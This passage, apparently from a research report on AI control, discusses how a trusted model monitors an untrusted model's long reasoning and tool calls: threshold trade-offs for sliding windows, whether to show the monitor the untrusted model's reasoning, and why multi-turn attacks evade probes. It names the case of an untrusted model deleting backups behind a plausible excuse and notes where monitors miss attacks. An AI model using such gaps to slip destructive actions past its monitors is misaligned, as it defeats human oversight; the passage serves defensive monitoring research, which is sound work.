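When a model reasons at length before answering, a sliding window has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless window in a million exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, a 1,000-token answer raises a false alarm about one time in 1,000, and a 100,000-token transcript about one time in ten. Keeping the false-alarm rate per transcript constant requires a higher threshold for longer transcripts, which makes a short harmful passage harder to catch in them.

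The operator must also decide whether to include U's reasoning in T's input. Correct conclusions may look surprising without it, but including it means that a plausible excuse for deleting the backups will make the deletion look likely. Scoring the action both ways might help, since a large difference would show that the justification for the action depends on what U wrote.

Tool use adds text that U did not write, such as web pages and error messages. T needs to read this text as context, but the tokens in it should not count towards the score. The few tokens of a command should be scored separately from the surrounding explanation. The check also has to finish before the command runs, which causes some delay, as it did in CLEANGEN.

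Harm that builds up gradually is harder to detect than a single bad request. Kramár and colleagues' ten-token probe missed 9 percent of short attack prompts but 26 percent of attacks spread over several conversation turns. Rounding may also matter more for agents. Koziev and colleagues did not test long reasoning or tool calls, but they warn that one changed token could alter which tool a model chooses and everything it does afterward.
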